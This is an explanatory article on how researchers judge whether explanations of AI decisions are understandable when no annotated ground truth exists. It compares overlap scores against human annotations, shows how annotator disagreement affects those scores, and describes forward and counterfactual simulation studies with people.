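# Testing with people whether explanations of AI decisions are understandable when no annotated ground truth exists

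## What it means for an explanation of an AI decision to be understandable

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data, and the resulting models contain so many numbers that neither users nor developers can tell by inspecting them why a system refused a loan or flagged a medical scan. XAI methods supply an explanation with the output. The recipients may be doctors, loan applicants, engineers or regulators, who want different things from it.

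Some explanations misdescribe the model, and others describe it correctly but in a form that nobody can use. Researchers can test an explanation by asking people to mark, in advance, the part of each input that justifies the correct answer, and then comparing the explanation with those marks. They can also give people the explanation and measure what they can do with it. The second test matters most where nobody has marked the inputs or where people would disagree about the marks.

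### Forms of explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. It therefore labelled a husky on snow as a wolf.

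An explanation of that output could take several forms. A heatmap colours each part of the photograph according to how much it contributed to "wolf". Underneath the colours lies a feature attribution, which is a list of importance scores, one for each part of the input. Many methods obtain the scores by altering one part, running the model again and recording the difference. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, give the general formula, which in words is:

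importance of a part = *f*(whole input) − *f*(input with that part altered)

Here *f* is the model's score for the output being explained. Suppose the score for "wolf" is 0.90 on the whole photograph, 0.20 with the snow covered and 0.88 with the dog covered. The snow then has an importance of 0.70 and the dog 0.02, so the heatmap is bright over the snow and pale over the dog.

Highlighted words are the equivalent for text. If a similar classifier worked from captions, the explanation might highlight "snow" in "a husky resting in the snow". An explanation by similar examples would show the training photographs closest to the new one by the model's measure, here wolves in snow. A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to the input that would change the model's output. *iFlip* (2026), a paper on generating such changes for text, defines it this way for the participants in its user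 study. The husky's counterfactual is the same dog on grass, which the model labels "husky".

Free text is the most flexible form of explanation and the hardest to check. "The animal is standing in snow, like the wolves in the training photographs" and "the grey coat and pointed ears suggest a wolf" read equally well, but only the first is true of this classifier. Language models readily write such explanations for their own answers. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these self-explanations are convincing but of doubtful accuracy, because a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without information about how the answer arose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, presents evidence that self-explanations help predict what a model will do, although some mislead.

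Feature attribution is still heavily used in practice. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 71% reported using feature attribution, across 16 techniques.

### Three things called "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the correct answers researchers score a model against. In work on explanations, it has at least three meanings, and the photograph of the husky on snow shows how they differ.

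| Meaning | Definition | For the husky on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Task label | The correct answer to the task | "Husky" |
| Evidence annotation | A mark made by people showing which part of the input justifies the answer | A box around the dog |
| The model's actual reason | What drove the model's output | The snow |

The task label shows that the output "wolf" is wrong, but neither it nor the evidence annotation shows why the classifier made the mistake. People draw the box around the dog because the dog makes the label true, and they would draw the same box for an excellent classifier. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object on these grounds to the common practice in image research of judging an explanation good if it picks out the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region. A heatmap that highlights the snow would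 match the box poorly, even though it correctly shows that the classifier relied on the snow.

The model's actual reason is the hardest of these to obtain. Ribeiro and colleagues knew it because they had deliberately built the flaw into their model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues construct artificial data, such as drawings of birds, so that they can remove a part such as a wing cleanly and see how the output changes. Removing part of a natural photograph leaves a gap that has to be filled, and the filling may also affect the output. For most models in use, nobody knows the actual reason, and explanation methods give conflicting explanations. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to a single prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while another method, Integrated Gradients, scored it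 as evidence in favour.

"Without ground truth" therefore usually means that the model's actual reason is unknown and no agreed evidence annotation exists. The task label may still be available, and researchers can then use it to score the decisions people make when shown an explanation.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and understandability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Some papers call it fidelity or correctness. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with the reasons people would give. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility a little more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and urge researchers to stop confusing it with faithfulness. Understandability is how well the intended users can grasp an explanation and use it to work out how the AI behaves.

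The US standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call an explanation "meaningful" if its intended recipients understand it, and use "explanation accuracy" for whether it correctly reflects the system's process. They add that a system's decision can be right or wrong regardless of whether the explanation describes it accurately.

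Whether an explanation is understandable depends on its intended users. An electrician can understand a circuit diagram that most homeowners cannot. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) accordingly defines understanding as one or more abilities held by a representative of a target group. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) treat understandability as a property of the explanation and understanding as the result in the user's mind, which implies that researchers have to observe actual users to find out whether an explanation is understandable. Users' own impressions of how well they understand are a poor substitute. In a study of heatmaps with 455 participants, Labarta and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 51% and an average confidence of 73%.

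An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two, as three bad explanations of the wolf classifier illustrate:

- **Faithful only.** A printout of every number in the classifier, with every multiplication it performs, accounts for the output exactly. No ordinary user could work with it, and nobody would offer it as a reason for calling an animal a wolf.
- **Plausible only.** A heatmap that is bright over the dog's face matches what people look at. Users see at once what it depicts, but they would conclude that the classifier responds to the animal and would then be wrong about huskies on snow.
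- **Understandable only.** Consider the rule "the output is 'wolf' for photographs taken in winter". The classifier has no information about dates, and no one would name the season as a reason. Anyone can follow the rule, though, and because snow and winter go together it would predict many outputs correctly.

The winter rule illustrates a limit of experiments with people. Good performance by users is evidence that an explanation is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

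The snow heatmap is the opposite of the heatmap over the dog's face. It is faithful and understandable, but snow is an absurd reason for answering "wolf", and the heatmap was informative because the reason was absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The study had no comparison group, and the students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, so a second look may account for part of the change.

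### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by how closely each test resembles real use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with experts doing their real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and researchers measure whether the explanations improve the results, such as by helping to catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline for comparison. This level gives the most direct evidence and costs the most.

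*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task, so that lay participants can take part. Researchers might show participants two explanations and ask which is better. They might also ask participants to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or to say how the input would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation). Such tests are cheaper and easier to control than tests on the real task. Their value depends on whether the simplified task preserves what matters in the real one, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem.

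*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no participants. Researchers instead compute a score as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation. They also allow it when a method is immature or experiments with people would be unethical.

Comparing an explanation with evidence annotations belongs with the computed scores rather than the tests with people. Although people drew the annotated boxes, no participant sees the explanation.

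### Annotations for uncontentious tasks, experiments for complicated ones

In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) recommend using human annotations for "uncontentious tasks", such as detecting objects in pictures, and scoring an explanation by how much it overlaps the region annotators marked. They consider this check objective because the annotations do not change between user groups. For complicated tasks, where annotations may differ between groups, they recommend user studies. Hate speech detection is a clear example of a contentious task. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that annotators with different backgrounds and values may give the same post different labels and reasons, so a single reference explanation would make one group's view the standard for everyone.

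Both halves of the rule concern what Yang and colleagues call "persuasibility", which is how useful an explanation is to human users, as measured by their satisfaction or comprehension. The term is awkward because it combines usefulness, comprehension and satisfaction, when a person can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it. Yang and colleagues assess faithfulness separately, by altering the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's output changes. Annotation checks, such as measuring overlap with a human-drawn box, assess a third property, plausibility.

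When annotators agree, their annotations provide a consistent standard for judging explanations, but the agreement is about the task and gives no information about the model. People readily agree on where the dog is in a photograph, yet the annotation check would still score the misleading heatmap, which highlights the dog's face, above the accurate one, which highlights the snow. The rule is sound advice for measuring plausibility, but finding out whether users understand the classifier may require an experiment even when every annotator draws the same box.

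Yang and colleagues themselves warn that researchers who pursue user satisfaction too far may produce explanations that persuade users instead of interpreting the system. They cite a finding that people's satisfaction with explanations had no clear relation to their accuracy. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and feared that tuning explanations to human preferences would build people's cognitive biases into them.

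Recent work with language models gives the warning some support. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 57% of the answers as correct. Those who also read an argument for the answer, written after the fact, accepted 66%. Their judgements were also slightly more accurate (58% against 54%), so the arguments did more than persuade. A group that read arguments both for and against each answer accepted 57% and judged 60% correctly. With 25 people in each group, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also asked how helpful each explanation was for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. Participants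 gave the lowest ratings to the model's own reasoning traces, the text it had generated on the way to the answer, and to summaries of them. The better-rated arguments came from a model that had played no part in producing the answers.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the 18,254 papers. They did not count comparisons with human-annotated data as human studies. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss any paper that ran a user study without using those terms in its title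 or abstract. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

A survey of a narrower literature found a somewhat higher share of papers with user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Their survey did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

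Existing studies vary a good deal in quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many did little more than ask participants whether they thought the method was explainable or have them compare it with a plainly worse alternative.

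## How explanations are checked against human annotations, and when that fails

Evidence annotations take time and money to collect, but researchers can then use them to score any number of explanation methods without recruiting more people. They turn each explanation into a region or a set of words and measure how much it overlaps with the annotations. The score depends on choices made in both of these steps and in collecting the annotations.

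### Collecting the annotations

For *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), Mohseni and Ragan asked ten people to outline the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They then overlaid the ten outlines of each photograph, giving more weight to pixels that more people had enclosed. For text, two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted the words in newsgroup articles that identified the topic as electronics or medicine. For a larger follow-up, *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), Mohseni, Block and Ragan recruited ten online workers for each of 1,100 images and 400 documents.

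The usual benchmark for text is ERASER (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which combines seven datasets where people marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues note that annotators often mark enough evidence to justify the answer, but not all of it. Someone annotating a long film review might stop after three phrases of praise, and an explanation that highlighted a fourth would lose points even though that phrase also supports the answer. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for exhaustive annotations of some of the test data.

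### Turning the explanation into marks

Most annotations are yes-or-no marks, whereas a feature attribution gives every word or pixel a graded score. To compare the two, researchers usually treat the *k* highest-scoring words or pixels as marked. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, set *k* to the average number of words that annotators had marked in the same text. A larger *k* captures more of the annotated words but also more unannotated ones, so the choice of *k* alone can raise or lower a method's measured agreement with the annotations.

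### Computing the overlap

Let *E* be the set of words the explanation marks and *A* the set the annotators mark. The common measures are:

- **Token F1** combines precision, *P* = |*E* ∩ *A*| / |*E*|, with recall, *R* = |*E* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|. The formula is F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which researchers average over all the texts.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is |*E* ∩ *A*| / |*E* ∪ *A*|, the number of shared words divided by the number that either side marked. It works equally well for pixels.
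- **The pointing game** uses only the single highest-scoring point. A hit occurs if that point lies inside the annotation, and accuracy is hits / (hits + misses).
- **Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** needs no cut-off. Researchers go down the explanation's ranking one word at a time, computing precision and recall at each step *k*, and add up (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) × *P*ₖ.

Suppose a model classifies this film review as positive: "A slow, strange and tender film that rewards patience with real warmth." The explanation ranks "warmth" highest, followed by "tender", "rewards", "real", "patience", "film", "strange" and "slow", and marks the top four. Two groups of people agree that the review is positive. Group A marks "tender", "rewards", "patience" and "warmth" as the evidence. Group B, which likes slow and strange films, marks "slow", "strange", "tender" and "patience".

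| Measure | Against group A | Against group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Token F1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| IoU | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Match at an IoU threshold of 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| AUPRC | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The model, its output and the explanation are the same in both columns. Four words picked at random from the twelve would average an F1 of 0.33, so the explanation scores far better than chance against group A's marks and worse than chance against group B's.

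The AUPRC figures come from the ranking. Group A's words are in first, second, third and fifth place, where the precisions are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, which average 0.95. Group B's words are in second, fifth, seventh and eighth place, where the average is 0.46. Because AUPRC also counts words just below the cut-off, the two groups' scores are closer together than they are with a match threshold.

Scores with the same name are not always comparable across papers. DeYoung and colleagues calculate IoU-F1 by counting a marked passage as correct if its IoU with an annotated passage exceeds 0.5, then computing F1 from those matches. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold in the main text but gives the formula 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) in an appendix. For a single text, that formula is algebraically equal to token F1. In the example, both are 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75.

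A score also needs a baseline. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the pointing game, included a dummy method that always pointed at the centre of the image. On a standard set of photographs, the dummy scored 69.5%, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. The best real method scored 85.1%. On harder photographs, where the object was small and other objects were present, the dummy scored 42.6% and the best method 72.3%.

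### What the check assumes

Researchers who use an overlap score to measure an explanation's quality must assume that somebody can supply the annotation, that people broadly agree on it, and that the model uses the evidence people use. The last assumption is unnecessary if they only want to measure plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues claim only that agreement with human marks measures plausibility, and Mohseni and colleagues assume from the start that the explanations they score are faithful.

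### When people do not know what to mark

Far fewer people could underline the words that show a language model wrote an essay than could outline a cat in a picture. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) chose the detection of machine-generated text as the task for *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* because the features that matter are poorly understood and may be unintuitive. *M4* (2023), a study of such detectors, gave human annotators 100 texts from Reddit and a repository of scientific papers, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. A detector trained on similar texts did much better than the annotators. People who can't reliably tell which texts are machine-written can't be expected to mark the evidence accurately.

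Schoenegger and colleagues built a substitute for the missing annotations. They joined random sentences from human-written and machine-written documents into hybrid documents and recorded each sentence's source. An explanation counted as a hit if its top-ranked word came from a machine-written sentence when the detector labelled the hybrid "machine", or from a human-written sentence when the label was "human".

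This pointing game needs no annotators, but it assumes that the detector's output depends on the sentences whose origin matches that output. This may not hold. In another experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues noticed that replacing words at random shifted the detectors' output towards "human", probably because the text became less coherent. Hybrids made of unrelated sentences are also incoherent, so a detector might label one "human" because of the abrupt joins rather than the content of the human sentences. The pointing game is also coarse, since any word in a matching sentence counts as a hit.

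In specialised fields, suitable annotators may be scarce, and annotations by lay people may be the wrong standard. DeYoung and colleagues hired doctors to mark the evidence in reports of clinical trials. They expected the doctors to agree closely because of their expertise, but did not collect overlapping annotations, so they could not measure agreement. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) includes texts about forced labour and acknowledges that legal scholars might have marked them differently from its annotators.

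### When people mark different things

Agreement between annotators varies with the task. For six of the ERASER datasets, DeYoung and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest figure, for checking factual claims against sources, comes from only 24 documents. For three of the datasets, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which raises the figure.

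Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Chiang and Lee had online workers mark words in 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative, under seven versions of the task. Workers marked 21% of the words on average when told to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the label, and 45% when shown examples with whole phrases highlighted.

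The wording also changed which explanation method agreed better with the annotations. Integrated Gradients scored higher than the simpler Gradient method under the removal instruction (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 against 0.42) but lower after the phrase examples (0.34 against 0.41). With 100 sentences and no margins of error, small shifts may be noise, but the score for Integrated Gradients fell by 0.13, while Gradient's fell by 0.01. Chiang and Lee had already screened out careless workers. In an earlier round on a commonsense quiz, 17% of the annotations from workers with approval ratings above 80% contained no marked words, even though Chiang and Lee had warned that they would reject such submissions.

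Other disagreement reflects who the annotators are. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected annotations from 744 people in six equal groups: Black, Latino and white participants, each divided into those under 36 and those over 37. The texts came from SST-2, the DynaSent customer reviews, and CoS-E, the commonsense quiz that Chiang and Lee also used. Each participant labelled about ten texts and marked the words that supported each label. One member of each group annotated each text. To separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about the answer, Jakobsen and colleagues analysed only the 522 texts on which all six annotators chose the same label.

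Even on those texts, the groups marked different words. Young Black participants' marks overlapped least with the others', especially on the sentiment datasets, while white participants' marks were on average closer to everyone else's. Jakobsen and colleagues then used two attribution methods to extract explanations from 16 language models and compared them with each group's marks. The explanations generally matched the marks of older and white annotators best. SST-2 was a partial exception, since the explanations matched young white annotators' marks better than older white annotators', and on CoS-E the match differed little between groups.

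The average gap in token F1 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, which is small in absolute terms but nearly a fifth of the average score of 0.29. A model's agreement with a group on labels did not predict its agreement with that group on evidence, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the gap.

The size and cause of the gaps are uncertain. One person per group annotated each text, so individual quirks add noise to every comparison, although averaging over many texts reduces it. The participants who annotated CoS-E received the removal instruction, whereas those who annotated the sentiment datasets had to mark all the evidence, so the narrower gaps on CoS-E may be partly due to the wording. Jakobsen and colleagues also had to replace many participants whose stated ethnicity differed from their recruitment profile, most often people whom the platform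 listed as Latino and who described themselves as white. The 16 models are small by current standards and belong to an older type that classifies text instead of generating it, so the finding that carries over to newer systems is that people can agree on an answer and still mark different evidence for it.

#### Merging annotations in hate speech detection

When annotators disagree, researchers have to merge their marks before computing an overlap. Majority voting keeps a word if more than half the annotators marked it. A union keeps every word that anyone marked. Graded annotations, which some papers call "soft", give each word a weight based on how many people marked it.

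Muscato and colleagues studied the effect in two datasets. HateXplain contains about 20,000 English social media posts, with three annotators per post, and HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, with two expert annotators per comment. Agreement on the highlighted words was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average IoU between annotators in the English data was only 0.35, so a typical annotator's highlights would fall short of the usual 0.5 threshold when scored against another annotator's.

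One of their examples, a post attacking supporters of immigration, shows the effect of merging annotations. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it merely offensive. Only the third marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A majority vote deletes all three words, which removes most of what distinguished the third annotator's reading. A union keeps them but gives them the same weight as "immigration", which everyone marked. Graded annotations would give each of them a third of that weight.

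Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers with two existing methods, MRP and SRA, both of which use human highlights during training. They varied how they merged the highlights and scored the resulting explanations in several ways. These are some of the results for the English posts:

| Training method and annotations | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
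| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| SRA, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA, graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

IoU-F1 and AUPRC are both supposed to measure plausibility, but across the configurations that Muscato and colleagues tested, the correlation between them was 0.01 on English posts and 0.35 on Portuguese comments. With majority annotations, SRA is far ahead of MRP on IoU-F1 but almost level on AUPRC. Switching MRP from majority to union annotations more than triples its IoU-F1 but cuts its AUPRC by two-thirds. For SRA, majority annotations are slightly better than graded ones on IoU-F1 but worse on the other two measures.

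The experiment cannot isolate how merging annotations affects the score, because changing the training annotations also changed the models. The correlations rest on about ten configurations per dataset, with one random seed per model. Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded and other less rigid annotations generally give better results. This holds less well for the Portuguese data, where SRA with majority annotations came first on all three plausibility measures. The experts there agreed more, so there was less disagreement for graded annotations to preserve. The results more firmly support the conclusion that a researcher who reports one way of merging and one measure could have named a different winner by choosing others.

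### When the model uses other evidence

The wolf classifier was flawed on purpose, but ordinary networks can also rely on things annotators would not mark. In the pointing game, attention maps for "sink" sometimes peaked on the tap. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* attributes this to the network, because taps and sinks usually appear together in photographs. These peaks counted as misses, even though the maps may well have accurately shown what the network used.

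Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark has the same ambiguity. They scored LIME's explanations of a widely used image classifier. LIME explains an output by fitting a simple model to the results of altering the input. Its precision was 0.39 and its recall 0.58. Mohseni and Ragan took the low precision as a sign that LIME highlighted irrelevant regions, such as patches of background in a picture of a cat. But the classifier may have used the background, in which case LIME's explanation was correct. An overlap score cannot show whether an explanation is wrong or the model relies on regions that people consider irrelevant.

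Even a network with perfect accuracy may not use every object that is relevant to the label. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated artificial images in which the objects at the centre and those at the edge were both relevant to the label. A network they trained on these images reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An accurate explanation of that network would have scored lower against an annotation of every relevant object, because it would have left out the ones in the centre.

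More accurate models do not necessarily rely on evidence closer to what people use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared importance maps from image classifiers with maps that people had produced for the same photographs. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, better classifiers matched people less well. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same comparison. The most accurate classifier tested labelled 85.8% of the images correctly, but its alignment with people was only 22%, about the same as that of a classifier with 63% accuracy. Alignment was measured as the correlation between human and model maps, scaled by how well people agree with one another. The result depends on the models' maps being faithful and covers only classifiers from 2022 and earlier, but it gives reason to doubt that the assumption will become true simply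 because models improve.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) used models' accuracy to measure how useful the words people mark in a text are to models. The marked words were good evidence for fact checking, reading comprehension and full-length film reviews, but poor evidence for spotting personal attacks on Wikipedia and for SST. SST is the dataset from which Chiang and Lee, and also Jakobsen and colleagues, took the film-review excerpts they had people annotate. A model that does well on those excerpts may therefore need words that annotators leave unmarked.

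### Whether graded or group-specific annotations repair the check

A defender of annotation checks could accept most of these criticisms but blame them on reducing people's marks to a single yes-or-no annotation. Graded annotations keep minority marks that a majority vote would delete. Mohseni and colleagues found their layered masks more effective for evaluating heatmaps than a plain outline of the object. The overlap formulas also extend easily to graded scores. If *a* is the explanation's score for a word and *g* is the word's weight in the annotation, Zhang and colleagues define precision as the sum of |*a* × *g*| divided by the sum of |*a*|, and recall as the same numerator divided by the sum of |*g*|.

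The film review shows a weakness in these formulas, however. Suppose ten people annotate it, eight from group A and two from group B, and each word's weight is the share of people who marked it. "Tender" and "patience" get 1, "rewards" and "warmth" get 0.8, and "slow" and "strange" get 0.2. The explanation's four words then have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.65. With two people from group A and eight from group B, F1 falls to 0.35. The graded score is an average of the two groups' separate scores, 0.75 and 0.25, weighted by how many members of each group the researcher happened to recruit, and it describes neither group's view. Grading also gives some weight to careless marks, because a word that one person in ten highlighted may reflect a minority reading or a slip.

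Reporting a separate score for each group is better. Scores of 0.75 for group A and 0.25 for group B show whose reasons the explanation resembles, without presenting one group's evidence as everyone's. But *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which models individual annotators' explanations, notes that few datasets record both disagreement over labels and distinct reasons for them. Muscato and colleagues found so few suitable datasets that they could not say whether their results extend beyond hate speech. Researchers must also decide in advance which groups matter, and age and ethnicity may be the wrong division for a given system. For a self-driving car, Yang and colleagues expect the important difference to be role, because engineers may want a detailed explanation for safety reasons, while a driver needs one short enough to take in on the road. Two sets of annotations of the same street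 scene would not capture that difference, because it concerns how much the explanation contains and how quickly someone can read it.

Separate scores therefore handle disagreement reasonably well where the data exist. They don't help with machine-written text, where every group would be guessing, or with the husky on snow, where every group would draw the same box. Whether a high overlap score predicts how well people will do with an explanation is a separate empirical question. In the film review, members of group B might follow the explanation and correctly conclude that the model responds to "warmth", even though none of them would have marked that word.

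## Testing whether people can predict what the AI will do

Someone who understands how an AI behaves should be able to predict its output on an input they haven't seen before. To test this understanding, researchers show people an input, ask what the AI will output, and compare their answers with its actual output. The AI's output serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to mark any evidence, and the test works where annotation checks fail, as with machine-written text and the husky on snow.

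Researchers don't need a task label either. For the husky on snow, the correct response is "wolf", because that is what the classifier outputs. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classification, separately scores whether participants match the model's output, right or wrong, and whether they pick the true class. A participant may therefore name the bird correctly but fail to predict the model's mistake. Many papers call the property that prediction tests measure "simulatability".

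### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, write the two main versions of the test in a common notation. An input is a list of attributes, **x** = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and the AI turns it into one of two outputs, *ŷ* = *f*(**x**), where *ŷ* is −1 or +1. In forward simulation, the participant sees **x**, with or without an explanation, and gives a prediction, *y̌*. Over *N* trials:

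forward accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ **1**(*y̌*ₖ = *ŷ*ₖ)

The symbol **1**( ) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of trials on which the participant's prediction matched the AI's output.

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees **x** and *ŷ* and changes one attribute to produce a new input, **x**′, that should reverse the output. The researchers run the AI on the new input and count a success if the output has changed:

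counterfactual accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ **1**(*f*(**x**′ₖ) ≠ *ŷ*ₖ)

Other researchers use the second term for a slightly different task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal (2020) with a version where the participant sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the new output after the researcher changes the input. With the wolf classifier, participants would predict the output if the same dog stood on grass. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' version, they would alter the photograph until the classifier output "husky", which is harder because they have to find the change themselves.

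Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave both of their tasks to 340 people. One AI model classified wines as high or low quality and another classified mushrooms as poisonous or edible, each from six attributes. Some participants received a numerical weight for each attribute. Multiplying each weight by the attribute's value and adding the results gives a total whose sign indicates the output. Others received rules as a decision tree, and a third group received a mixture of the two.

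When an explanation uses weights, counterfactual simulation means working backwards from the total to a change in a feature. In a preliminary study, one student was shown a mushroom with a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for its height. The student worked out that 290 / 90 is a little over 3 and decided to reduce the height by 4, which takes the total below zero.

In the main study, participants did worse on the counterfactual task than on the forward one. On the wines, participants with weights reversed the AI's output on 43.6% of trials and those with rules on 26.8%. These rates are hard to compare with forward scores, because guessing gives 50% on the forward task but has no fixed success rate on the counterfactual one. A change in the right direction also fails if it is too small. Participants with rules made smaller changes, probably because they remembered the tree's exact thresholds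 and stopped just past them, but the tree only approximates the AI, so crossing its threshold does not guarantee a new output. Some of the gap between rules and weights may therefore reflect cautious editing rather than poorer understanding.

### Leakage

An explanation can give away the AI's output without showing how the AI reached it. Suppose a heatmap method drew every "wolf" map in red and every "husky" map in blue. Participants who saw the maps would soon predict the classifier's output perfectly without learning how it uses snow. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar imaginary method to explain why a forward simulation test should not show people the explanation of the output they are predicting.

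Researchers can fix this by showing explanations only while participants are learning, then testing them on new inputs without explanations. Participants can't use a colour code in the test, but they can still apply a rule they learned, such as "it answers 'wolf' when there is snow". Colin and colleagues use this design, as does *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), in which participants learned from heatmaps laid over time-series plots.

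If people can't see the explanation while making predictions, the test also measures their memory, and how much this affects the results depends on the form of the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested the same people with and without the explanation in view. When the explanation consisted of rules, participants predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines with the rules in view, but 63.9% for both from memory. When it consisted of weights, the difference was not significant.

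The study design can therefore determine which form of explanation looks better. On the mushroom task, with the explanation in view, participants scored 78.7% with rules and 65.6% with weights. On the wine task, working from memory, they scored 63.9% with rules and 72.3% with weights. The study cannot show whether either form is better than no explanation, because every participant learned from explanations at some stage.

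Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid the explanation's prediction during the test, but participants who could see the decision tree could work out that prediction by following the tree to its end. The prediction matched the AI's output on 90% of trials by design, so the score with rules in view measures both how well people can read a tree and what they know about the AI. Colin and colleagues reduced the demand on memory differently, by letting participants look back at the latest training examples during the test, but they showed the new images without explanations.

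### Prior knowledge

Participants can also predict an accurate AI's answers without knowing anything about it. Someone who answers "husky" for every photo of a husky will match a good classifier most of the time.

The size of this problem is easy to calculate for a task with two possible answers. Let *a* be the share of test inputs on which the AI is right, and *h* the chance that a participant's own answer to the task is right. A participant who ignores the AI and just does the task matches its output whenever both are right or both are wrong:

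expected score = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

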